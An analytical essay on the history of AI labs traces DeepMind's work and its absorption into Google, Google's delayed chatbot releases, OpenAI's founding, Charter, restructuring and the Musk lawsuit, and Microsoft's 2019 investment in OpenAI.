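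DeepMind spent Google's money on problems that no product manager would have chosen. Hassabis explained the choices at Stanford in June 2026, in a conversation McDowell published. DeepMind started with games because a program can practise them endlessly and safely, and the score shows whether it is improving. DeepMind used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards that follow. Until then, researchers had mostly applied the method to toy problems.

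Before Google bought it, DeepMind began with the Atari game Pong. Its program received only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen and was not told where the ball was. For months it lost every game 21–0 while the company's money ran down, and Hassabis wondered whether they had started ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, then a game, and the team applied the same method to other Atari games.

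Go was a much harder test. Chess programs such as Deep Blue combined rules written by experts with a fast search through possible moves. That approach had never worked for Go, where all the pieces are worth the same and strong players rely on patterns and intuition. AlphaGo learned from games which moves looked promising and searched only among those. It beat the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in 2016 and found strategies that professionals had not discovered in centuries of play.

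Hassabis started AlphaFold as soon as the team got back from Seoul. It was meant to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, which he saw as a search through an enormous number of possibilities, like Go. Biologists had worked out only about 150,000 structures, few for a learning system to train on, and most people thought a solution was at least ten or twenty years away. DeepMind's team succeeded, predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins and released them all for free. Hassabis says Google's executives agreed to this easily, and he doubts that every company would have.

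The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026), a hostile review of Mallaby's biography, counters that DeepMind made no products, that "Google was buying the man", and that AlphaFold has so far discovered no proteins. The last complaint is beside the point, since AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins biologists already know about. The rest is roughly right for 2014. In its first years at Google, DeepMind mostly gave the company prestige and a strong research staff. It redirected some of Google's money towards science and AGI, but did not much affect the rest of the company.

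### Why DeepMind was slow to use the transformer

The design behind today's language models came from Google researchers outside DeepMind. In 2017 eight of them, including Noam Shazeer of Google Brain, published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer. Earlier language networks processed a text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward, which made them slow to train and prone to losing information from earlier in the text. For each word, a transformer calculates how relevant every other word is, then blends information from the other words into its representation of that word, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. It repeats this over many layers. A computer can do these calculations for all the words at once, so researchers can train transformers on vast amounts of text using chips that run many calculations in parallel.

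DeepMind's leaders had reasons for not rushing towards language. According to the publisher's description of Mallaby's book, as listed by the bookseller Books Mandala, DeepMind never saw large language models as the only path to AGI, and ChatGPT took it by surprise. Its own successes were with games and proteins, which offered a clear objective, and in games the program could also learn by acting. A language model learns by predicting the next word in text that people have already written, and in 2017 it was not obvious that a program could learn to reason this way.

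DeepMind relied heavily on the transformer's attention mechanism in the second version of AlphaFold. In December 2021 it announced Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A few months later its Chinchilla study found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. A model a quarter of Gopher's size did better when trained on more than four times as much text, and this finding changed how the field trained its models. In September 2022 DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow rules and support its answers with evidence, but did not let anyone outside use it. Still, DeepMind was late to decide that language models were the most important approach to AI, and even later to think of them as a product.

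### Who held back Google's chatbots?

Google had working chatbots well before ChatGPT. In January 2020 its researchers published a paper on Meena, which Daniel De Freitas and Shazeer, who had joined Google in 2000, had helped to build. Shazeer argued in an internal memo that language models would come to dominate the world's computing. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that the two had asked to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, build it into Google's voice assistant and offer the public a demonstration. Executives turned them down, in at least one case because the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Pichai asked them to stay but did not promise a release. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which let people talk to invented characters.

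Google showed Meena's successor, LaMDA, on stage in May 2021 but did not open it to the public. In the summer of 2022 an engineer, Blake Lemoine, told the press that LaMDA was sentient, and Google dismissed him. Executives had worried about this sort of publicity. When employees asked in December 2022 whether ChatGPT meant that Google had missed its chance, Dean replied that a company of Google's size faced more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and had to move more conservatively. Shazeer has given a similar but more critical explanation, saying that large companies face too much brand risk to launch anything fun.

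Very little of this caution came from people who feared AGI. Google's best-known internal critic of large language models was Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. She lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper about the models, though Google said she had resigned. Her concerns included bias and misinformation, and she has been scathing about the pursuit of AGI. Shazeer, who was pressing for release, expected more from the technology than almost anyone else at Google.

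DeepMind is a partial exception, because Hassabis's reasons for caution did concern the power of the technology. Early in 2023 he told *Time* that he advocated "not moving fast and breaking things" with AI, and that DeepMind was considering a private test of Sparrow. But Sparrow was DeepMind's own chatbot, and there is no good evidence that he or Legg stopped Google from releasing Meena or LaMDA.

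Google may also have been protecting its search business, but this is harder to establish. A chatbot gives one answer where a search page can show several advertisements, so Google had an obvious reason to wait, but the executives' reported objections concerned safety and reputation. Their behaviour after OpenAI released ChatGPT is more informative. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. In April 2023, employees told Bloomberg that the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up (Fortune, 2023).

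LaMDA was not much safer than it had been ten weeks earlier, but Google now had more to lose by holding it back. Part of the change may have been innocent, since millions of people had by then got used to a chatbot that made mistakes, and Google risked less embarrassment by releasing another. Still, most of Google's earlier caution looks like an effort to protect its reputation, and it ended when a competitor threatened something the company valued more.

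To get Shazeer back, Google agreed in August 2024 to license Character.AI's technology in a deal that The Wall Street Journal put at $2.7 billion. Shazeer and De Freitas both returned to Google. StationLM, a site that summarises podcasts, describes the deal as part of a pattern in which Google loses researchers, including Dario Amodei, to start-ups and later buys talent at a premium. Shazeer became one of the leaders of Gemini, then left again in June 2026 for OpenAI.

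### ChatGPT and the merger

After ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business. Hassabis's reaction was "This is war," according to TBPN Digest's account of the interview with Mallaby.

Google merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 and put Hassabis in charge. He has said the reason was practical, because language models now needed so much computing power that even Google could not support two leading projects. The merger put researchers from both laboratories to work on a single model, Gemini, with shared code and set goals. Hassabis told Fortune that it took another year to eighteen months to rebuild Google's internal systems so that each new model could go quickly into Search, YouTube and Chrome. He called Google DeepMind the company's "engine room" and said he was proud of having started a "shipping culture".

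It worked by the usual commercial standards. Late in 2025 Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals, and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. Mallaby told Axios that the surprise was how effectively "Google plus Demis counterpunched", and he attributed this partly to Hassabis's competitive side, which people had underestimated (Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*). According to the same article, Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists do research without worrying much about revenue.

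That freedom shrank after the merger. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and was holding back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months. One researcher told the newspaper they could not imagine the laboratory publishing the transformer papers now. OpenAI built ChatGPT on that work, which Google published in 2017, so the new policy makes commercial sense. It is also a change for a laboratory that gave away AlphaFold.

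Research continued outside Gemini, including on robotics and world models, which learn to simulate an environment. But people on Gemini worked under heavy pressure. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), an engineer said that 60-hour weeks had become normal "because it is a race". Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward, because competition, notably with China, made it hard for any one company to slow down. Google did speed up DeepMind's work, as Hassabis had expected when he sold the company.

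### August 2026

In 2026 Google fell behind again. It promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but missed that date and another in July. One of Nolan's engineers traced the trouble to the previous summer, when Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals worked on coding and on agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. In one week in June Google lost Shazeer and John Jumper, who had shared the Nobel prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold. Jumper went to Anthropic.

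On 5 August, Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair of Google DeepMind and became chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, who had been there for 13 years, took over daily management as a senior vice-president under Pichai. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell about 5 percent. Dean announced his departure the same day, though a Google spokesperson said the two moves were unconnected. Dean told The New York Times that working outside a public company would let his team make decisions not purely in the company's financial interest.

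In their memos to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis divided the work between Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis. Kavukcuoglu got Gemini, the app, the developer teams and frontier research. Hassabis got "shaping the future of AGI", along with Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, and a role advising the people who run the models. He wrote that AGI was close and that he wanted time to focus on the big picture. Pichai wrote that Google had to accelerate.

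Part of this division already existed. In 2025 Pichai had made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, with the job of getting models into products faster. Reuters reported that he would move from London to California and report to Pichai in that role, while still answering to Hassabis as DeepMind's technology chief. Hassabis wrote in his memo that Kavukcuoglu and his fellow leaders had been responsible for the Gemini models "for a while". One engineer, who described Google co-founder Sergey Brin as very hands-on, told Nolan he had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited California.

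People disagreed about what the change meant. In Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Dan Shipper, who heads an AI subscription company, suggests that Google needed to catch up on coding, while Hassabis cared more about work that mattered less to today's competition, such as world models. Google denied the engineers' claim that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Google has since released Gemini 4, which is among the strongest public models, so the change did not lead to the collapse that some departing researchers predicted.

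In September Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI by its own researchers and outsiders. Its directors are Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute's opening essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, predicts that the remaining gaps will close soon, and lists loss of control over self-improving systems among the dangers. Legg told the Financial Times that it was too early to say AGI had arrived. He also called a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the release of the most advanced models "worth considering".

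The institute notes that its essays are not Google's official view. Its directors can argue in public for slower releases while Kavukcuoglu's teams work to release models sooner. This may still do some good, because governments and the public listen to Hassabis and Legg, and Google funds a platform where they can disagree with it. But two of the people most concerned about AGI now have less say in how fast Google builds it, although they have more time to write about it.

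### Redirected or absorbed?

There is a reasonable case that DeepMind changed Google's direction. In 2023 Google put Brain under DeepMind's chief executive rather than the reverse, and a DeepMind veteran runs the combined unit today. Pichai, who would not let the laboratory go, now writes that shaping the future of AGI is vitally important to Alphabet and to humanity. He probably would not have written that in 2014.

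Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Alphabet's capital spending, much of it on data centres and the chips inside them, was slightly lower in 2015. It was still only about $32 billion in 2023, then rose to about $52 billion in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025. Google began to spend on this scale after ChatGPT, nine years after the purchase. After 2023 DeepMind's people mostly worked on what Google needed. Gemini's basic design came from Brain, Google's own engineers designed its chips, and its priorities have been search, chat and now coding.

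DeepMind seems to have made Google better at AI but, for most of a decade, not much more ambitious. When Pichai decided to race, he had a large group of researchers who had spent years working towards AGI and a leader who wanted to win. Without them Google would probably still have raced, but more slowly and with Brain's researchers. The purchase may have done more to raise Google's ambitions by alarming Musk enough that he helped found OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT.

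## Did OpenAI's founders start the race they feared?

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, he would prefer "someone other than Google" to get there first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would get start-up-like pay if it worked. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation.

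Altman's argument depends on two premises, that AI is coming whatever anyone does and that it matters a great deal who builds it first. A person could accept both and still worry that a second developer would make the first one hurry. OpenAI's founders had this worry, and in 2018 they publicly promised to drop out of a late-stage race if a careful rival was about to win it. The company abandoned the promise in 2026.

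### A nonprofit to oppose Google

In a June 2015 email that became an exhibit when Musk sued him, Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people decide how to use it in hard cases: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes this email and most of the other exhibits. In October Altman proposed a Safety Board, starting with himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he planned to put a similar rule into the bylaws.

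Musk was afraid of DeepMind, and especially of its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. That August he had hosted the only meeting of DeepMind's ethics board. By November he wanted to call the new laboratory "Freemind", as the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". A few months later he told Greg Brockman, a co-founder who had been technology chief at the payments company Stripe, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Brockman testified in 2026 that the first thing he recalled Musk asking at an early dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?", according to Digitpatrox.

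The exhibits offer little evidence that Hassabis wanted to rule anybody. They do contain gossip, including a story Altman had passed on that some DeepMind staff met in a London coffee shop without their phones so that Hassabis couldn't overhear them. From 2016 Hassabis was trying to get AGI out of Google's sole control through talks code-named Project Mario. Reid Hoffman, who pledged $1 billion to that effort, also covered OpenAI's salaries for a time in 2017. So two groups that shared a backer and much the same fear ended up competing.

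The founders announced OpenAI as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015. Without investors to repay, they said, it could aim at whatever was best for humanity. Nonprofit status also helped with hiring, since OpenAI could not match the largest offers from Google and Facebook. That November, Musk had proposed an independent charity in one email and written in another that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better.

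OpenAI entered a bidding war for researchers even though it was a nonprofit. On the day OpenAI was announced, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" for the whole team, and the day after the launch the founders raised each founding researcher's salary from $175,000 to $275,000. In February 2016 Musk asked for "a high sense of urgency". He guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating a real mind would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. That guess was far too high, but he based his plans on it.

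OpenAI's founders saw openness as the other safeguard, because if everybody had the technology, nobody could use it to dominate the rest. In January 2016 Hassabis wrote to Musk that this was "actually very dangerous" and linked to an essay. It argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, and a system can go from modest to overwhelming very quickly, then publishing everything helps whoever has the most hardware and the fewest scruples.

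Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the two students who had sold a company to Google with Hinton, largely conceded this to his co-founders. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". Within a month of the launch, OpenAI's leaders were privately treating open research as temporary, while many people outside took it for the organization's founding principle.

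### The price of keeping up

The nonprofit ran into trouble over computers, and Sutskever explained why in two emails of June and July 2017, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. He wrote that a large cluster used to let a laboratory run more experiments at once but not run any single experiment much faster, so a university group could compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to join hundreds of chips together on one experiment, which let a rich laboratory run an experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time. Sutskever thought 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly.

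He wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost about $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he thought AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware in total. OpenAI took in around $33 million in 2017, nearly all of it donations. At that rate, raising $10 billion would have taken about 300 years.

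If Sutskever was right, a nonprofit funded by donations could not counterbalance Google for long. Musk agreed that summer that OpenAI needed a for-profit company. He also worried about competition from China, and in July he forwarded a newspaper article on its plan to lead the world in AI, calling it "another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a three-stage path: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit company that also made hardware, and at some unknown date a government project.

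On 11 August, OpenAI's program beat top professionals at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that the win was "the triggering event" for the next step.

### The quarrel over who would control AGI

The next six weeks of bargaining were about shares and board seats. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with a majority of the shares and control of the first board. Altman told the jury in 2026 that an early figure for Musk's stake was 90 percent, and that the demand later fell but "always was a majority" (CTV News). A September draft gave Musk 51.2 percent and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about 11 percent each. Musk said his control would be temporary. He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence.

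Brockman and Sutskever were willing to accept a great deal from Musk, but they wanted an ironclad guarantee that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Shivon Zilis, an aide to Musk who carried messages between the two sides, summarized their position for him on 28 August. He called it "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company. He had already stopped his quarterly $5 million donations.

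On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want this, they wrote, but he had shown during the talks that control was extremely important to him. They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator.

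They were nearly as hard on Altman and themselves in the letter. They asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was really his main motive. They also admitted that they had kept quiet about control because they were thinking of the money they could make in two or three years. They compared this to the attitude of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AI. Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

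The letter is good evidence that the fear was sincere, because its writers had a lot to lose by sending it and were not expecting a lawsuit. Altman's recollections at the trial are weaker evidence, because by then he was a defendant. In one, reported by Fortune (2026), the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and he suggested it might pass to his children. But the letter's only objection is to Musk's power. Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise more money than Musk had first proposed and spend it on a larger data centre, so their fear of a dictator did nothing to slow OpenAI down.

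The founders then looked for other sources of money. They considered selling a digital currency, but the idea worried some of the safety staff and Musk refused to support it. At the end of January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He took up an idea from Andrej Karpathy, a founding OpenAI researcher whom he had hired away to Tesla the previous June. Karpathy wanted OpenAI to attach itself to Tesla and fund itself with revenue from self-driving cars. He also argued that a laboratory too poor to compete could make matters worse by publishing its research, because Google would copy it.

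Brockman still hoped to keep OpenAI a nonprofit if possible. He told Musk that the moral high ground was its best tool and that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". He added, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI said his departure would avoid a future conflict of interest, since Tesla was becoming more focused on AI. This was true but incomplete. Musk also texted Zilis that month that he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla, and that OpenAI had little chance of being a serious force if he concentrated on Tesla's AI. Zilis urged him to find a way to slow Hassabis down. Musk doubted that he could, and set out to compete with Hassabis instead.

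### The Charter

Two months after Musk left, OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles that Altman had sent him in draft. In its most unusual clause, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

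No other large developer had promised, as OpenAI did, to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI. The promise answered a real difficulty in Altman's case for a second laboratory. OpenAI could compete for as long as competition restrained Google, then withdraw when a close finish would have tempted everyone to cut corners. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how near it was to AGI. Its founders had just spent three years calling their main competitor a would-be dictator, so it is hard to imagine them judging that Google qualified.

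The clause also did nothing to slow the race before its final stage. In the same document, OpenAI said it had to be at "the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because safety and policy advocacy would not be enough. That requirement applied immediately, and meeting it cost far more than the founders could raise in donations.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, early in 2023, OpenAI still cited the Charter's promise to stop competing under certain conditions as evidence that its structure gave it the right incentives. Euronews (2026) reported that in April 2026 the company replaced the Charter's commitments with new principles that left the promise out. Earlier that month, Altman had written that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy was to share the technology so that nobody held the ring. Musk had used the same image in 2015. Unlike the Charter's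 promise, sharing the technology widely does not offer a way for one of the competitors to stop.

Nobody ever triggered the clause, so OpenAI did not break it. But the company dropped the promise when AGI seemed much closer than in 2018 and several rivals were level with it or ahead, which is roughly when keeping the promise might have required it to give something up.

### A seat bought for safety

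Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, tried to influence OpenAI from the inside. In March 2017 it announced a grant of $30 million over three years (Open Philanthropy 2017), and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which would give it a say in how OpenAI handled safety and governance. The $10 million a year equaled almost a third of what OpenAI took in during 2017.

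After Musk left, the board consisted of only Karnofsky, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Supporters of the arrangement say that Karnofsky made room for concerns about safety and pressed the other leaders to spend time on them. This is plausible, but that kind of influence leaves no record, and nobody has publicly identified a decision that he changed. OpenAI turned to profit-making while he was a director, and Zilis reported in 2017 that he had been "irked" by the idea and might have offered more money to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

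Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic, where he now works. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year and was one of the directors who briefly removed Altman in November 2023. Karnofsky has since acknowledged to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world on balance. If they are right, Open Philanthropy helped pay for the harm it was trying to prevent. The grant gave OpenAI money and the approval of people who worried about AI, and it gave the foundation one board vote for about four years.

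### A limit on profits

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company, OpenAI LP, to sell stakes to investors. In a public reply to Musk's lawsuit in March 2024, OpenAI said that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others, while AGI would take billions of dollars a year (OpenAI, 2024). Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise such sums (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026).

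The founders tried to limit investors' profits and control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. That cap was high, but the founders thought AGI might be worth far more. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and owed its duties to the mission. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those directors could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. A purple box on the term sheet advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

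Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, read OpenAI's term sheet and thought it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". He was wrong about the cap on investors' returns, which was unusual for a start-up, but right that people investing hundreds of millions of dollars would care about getting their money back. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. In October 2020 Altman texted Musk that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars" and that Microsoft was the least compromising way to get them.

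The cap on investors' returns lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a stated public purpose. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no limit on their value. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the company and the right to appoint its directors, so the mission retains some legal force.

OpenAI's mission statement also got shorter. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, shows that the nonprofit's 2024 tax filing cut several clauses down to one sentence, which says the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, emphasizes the removal of the word "safely". This matters less than it sounds, because OpenAI's Charter had already stated the mission that way, also without "safely". The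 2024 cut also removed the statement that OpenAI did not need to make a financial return. The founders had included that statement as a restraint at the beginning, but it was no longer true by 2024.

### Cautious releases and a hasty one

OpenAI's early conduct was in some ways more careful than anyone required. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in fluent paragraphs, and said it would not publish the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the smallest of four versions that month and larger ones in May and August, while outside researchers studied possible misuse. It released the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

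Critics called the delay a publicity stunt, and it did get OpenAI a lot of attention. The model also turned out not to be very dangerous. In August, two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the largest version, using about $50,000 worth of computing, so the delay protected the public for six months at most. It was still the clearest example of the founders' tempering influence. OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to hold back a model it was going to give away, and the delay established the idea that a laboratory might consider the risks before publishing.

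GPT-4 is a more mixed case. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In between, it hired more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour and trained the model to refuse harmful requests. It also consulted forecasters, who predicted that delaying the launch another six months and publicising it less would reduce how much it sped up competitors. OpenAI published this forecast alongside the model but did not wait the six months. It withheld the model's size and design from the technical report, citing both safety and "the competitive landscape".

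ChatGPT came out during those months of testing. The Atlantic, citing three people who were at the company, reported in November 2023 that staff had heard Anthropic was developing a chatbot. OpenAI's leaders then told employees that they had to launch one within weeks. The team put a chat window on an existing model, GPT-3.5, and the leaders called the result a "low-key research preview". Some employees were uneasy because the company was busy with GPT-4 and its tools for monitoring misuse were new. Others thought the risk was small because OpenAI had already tested the model thoroughly.

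The optimists were mostly right about the model, but nobody foresaw the reaction. The highest guess in an office betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week, and ChatGPT reached a million in five days. Google declared a code red within weeks. Toner later said that the board learned of the launch from Twitter, which fell far short of the "second key" that Altman had proposed in 2015.

The leaders also wanted to launch to get data on how people would use a chatbot, and because they believed in releasing AI gradually so that society could adjust. But if the report is accurate, OpenAI launched sooner because it feared that a rival would get there first, a concern already raised in the Charter. Former OpenAI staff had founded that rival, so it was not the company that OpenAI's founders had set out to oppose.

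### Musk's second rival, and the trial

Musk reacted to OpenAI as he had to DeepMind, by starting a competitor. In October 2022 he texted Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch", and in March 2023 he founded xAI. That same month he signed an open letter calling on laboratories to take a six-month pause from training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Musk later asked Zuckerberg whether he would join a bid for OpenAI, and in February 2025 xAI and other investors offered to buy all of its assets. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which Musk controls.

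Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, and later added Microsoft as a defendant. He accused them of turning a charity to which he had given $38 million into a business for their own enrichment. He wanted the court to remove Altman, undo the restructuring and send up to $134 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the nine jurors took about two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide unanimously that he had sued too late.

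Musk had three years to sue from the time he knew, or should have known, about the conduct he was challenging. The jury found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021 (Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026)). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)).

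The jury therefore never decided whether the co-founders had misused Musk's donations or broken promises to him, which jurors would have considered next, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. OpenAI won the case, but no court has found that it kept to its founding purpose. Even a ruling on the merits would have concerned charity law, not whether founding OpenAI made AI more dangerous. The trial is useful here mainly for its exhibits, though each side's lawyers chose the ones that helped them.

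The exhibits weaken Musk's account of himself as the defender of the nonprofit. In 2017 he agreed that OpenAI should have a for-profit arm, and that September he registered a company for the purpose. He says the arm was meant to stay small. He testified that "the tail shouldn't wag the dog", that there would be a profit limit, and that the for-profit would cease to exist once AGI was "figured out" (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). But in September 2017 he emailed Sutskever that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". Zilis told Brockman the same month, in a message OpenAI published, that Musk sounded fairly non-negotiable about holding 50 to 60 percent of the equity. These demands are hard to reconcile with a small arm that would one day close.

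### The defence of a second laboratory

The founders' best defence is that the alternative was a monopoly. In 2015 Google owned the two most impressive AI laboratories in the world and was designing its own chips. Page and Brin held a majority of the company's votes, and Page had dismissed Musk's fears for humanity. Google's only formal check on AGI was a board that met once. Musk testified that there was "no counterbalance", which was only a slight exaggeration.

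Later events strengthen the defence. Google refused to give DeepMind an independent board and eventually dropped its ban on weapons work, so the founders were right not to rely on its promises. It also kept capable chatbots to itself for more than two years. A monopolist might have kept doing so until its systems were much more powerful, then released them to a public and governments that had never seen anything similar. ChatGPT showed people what was coming while its failures were still mostly embarrassing rather than dangerous. Competition also lets researchers who object to their employer's conduct work elsewhere. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms in 2026 even though its rivals accepted them. If there had been only one laboratory, no other could have refused terms that it accepted.

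This argument is serious and probably justifies wanting a second laboratory, but it does less to justify the one the founders built. To act as a counterweight, OpenAI had to keep up with its rival, which meant giving up the restraints that were supposed to make it the better of the two. It gave up the nonprofit form to buy computers, stopped publishing its designs partly because of competitors, and dropped its limit on profits when investors wanted ordinary shares. By the end OpenAI still prevented a monopoly, but any other well-funded company would have done the same.

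The argument can also be repeated indefinitely. If distrust of Google justified OpenAI, then distrust of OpenAI justified Anthropic and xAI, and each new laboratory gave the others another reason to hurry. The Charter's promise to stand aside was the only part of the plan that addressed this problem.

Google was barely racing in 2015, when its capital spending was flat and DeepMind was working on games. OpenAI's founders mistook a well-funded, fairly unhurried research programme for an imminent threat, and hired and raised money accordingly. For seven years this caused a contest for researchers and prestige, with modest effects on safety. OpenAI started the dangerous race when it launched ChatGPT. It hurried the launch because of a rumour about Anthropic, which suggests that Anthropic could have started the race instead, perhaps within months. But Anthropic's founders had learned to build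 such models at OpenAI.

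## What changed at Microsoft, Meta and Amazon when they brought believers in?

Google took on its believers in 2014, before most large companies had an AI strategy that could serve as a baseline. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, Amazon hired the leaders of the start-up Adept in 2024, and Meta recruited a team to build superintelligence in 2025. Each company already had AI products and a public record of goals and spending, which allows a before-and-after comparison.

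The comparison is flawed because ChatGPT appeared in the middle of it. Every large technology firm then spent more on AI, whether or not it had hired anyone who expected AGI, so a rise in one firm's spending is weak evidence by itself. The order of events is more useful, because believers are unlikely to have caused a change that began well before they arrived.

### Microsoft and the fear of Google

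In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent a four-page email headed "Thoughts on OpenAI" to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates. It became public through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google, and Confino (2024) traces Microsoft's investment in AI back to the email. Scott had not taken the AI laboratories very seriously while they were competing at games, but he became "very, very worried" when he compared Google's ability to train large models with Microsoft's.

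Google had published the design of BERT, a language model with about 340 million parameters, but Microsoft's engineers needed about six months to train a copy because their computing systems were inadequate. Google had been putting its models into products, and Scott thought Gmail's autocomplete was "getting scarily good", according to The Decoder. Microsoft had clever researchers working on Bing, vision and speech, he wrote, but "their ambitions have also been constrained". He thought OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were having to invent better data centres and programming tools because of the scale of their ambitions.

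Engadget's *Microsoft's OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy* reports that Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, to explain why he wanted the OpenAI deal. So he had already made up his mind. The court released a heavily redacted version, but nothing in the visible parts suggests that Scott or Nadella expected AGI soon. They wanted the engineering that came from trying to build AGI.

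Microsoft announced its first $1 billion investment in OpenAI the next month. By May 2020 Microsoft, which had struggled to train BERT a year earlier, had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips. It made this change without hiring any believers.

### The clause about AGI

OpenAI's founders had quarrelled for months over who would control AGI, and they did not want to hand it to Microsoft. The licence they sold Microsoft covered only technology that fell short of AGI, which OpenAI's Charter defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built AGI.

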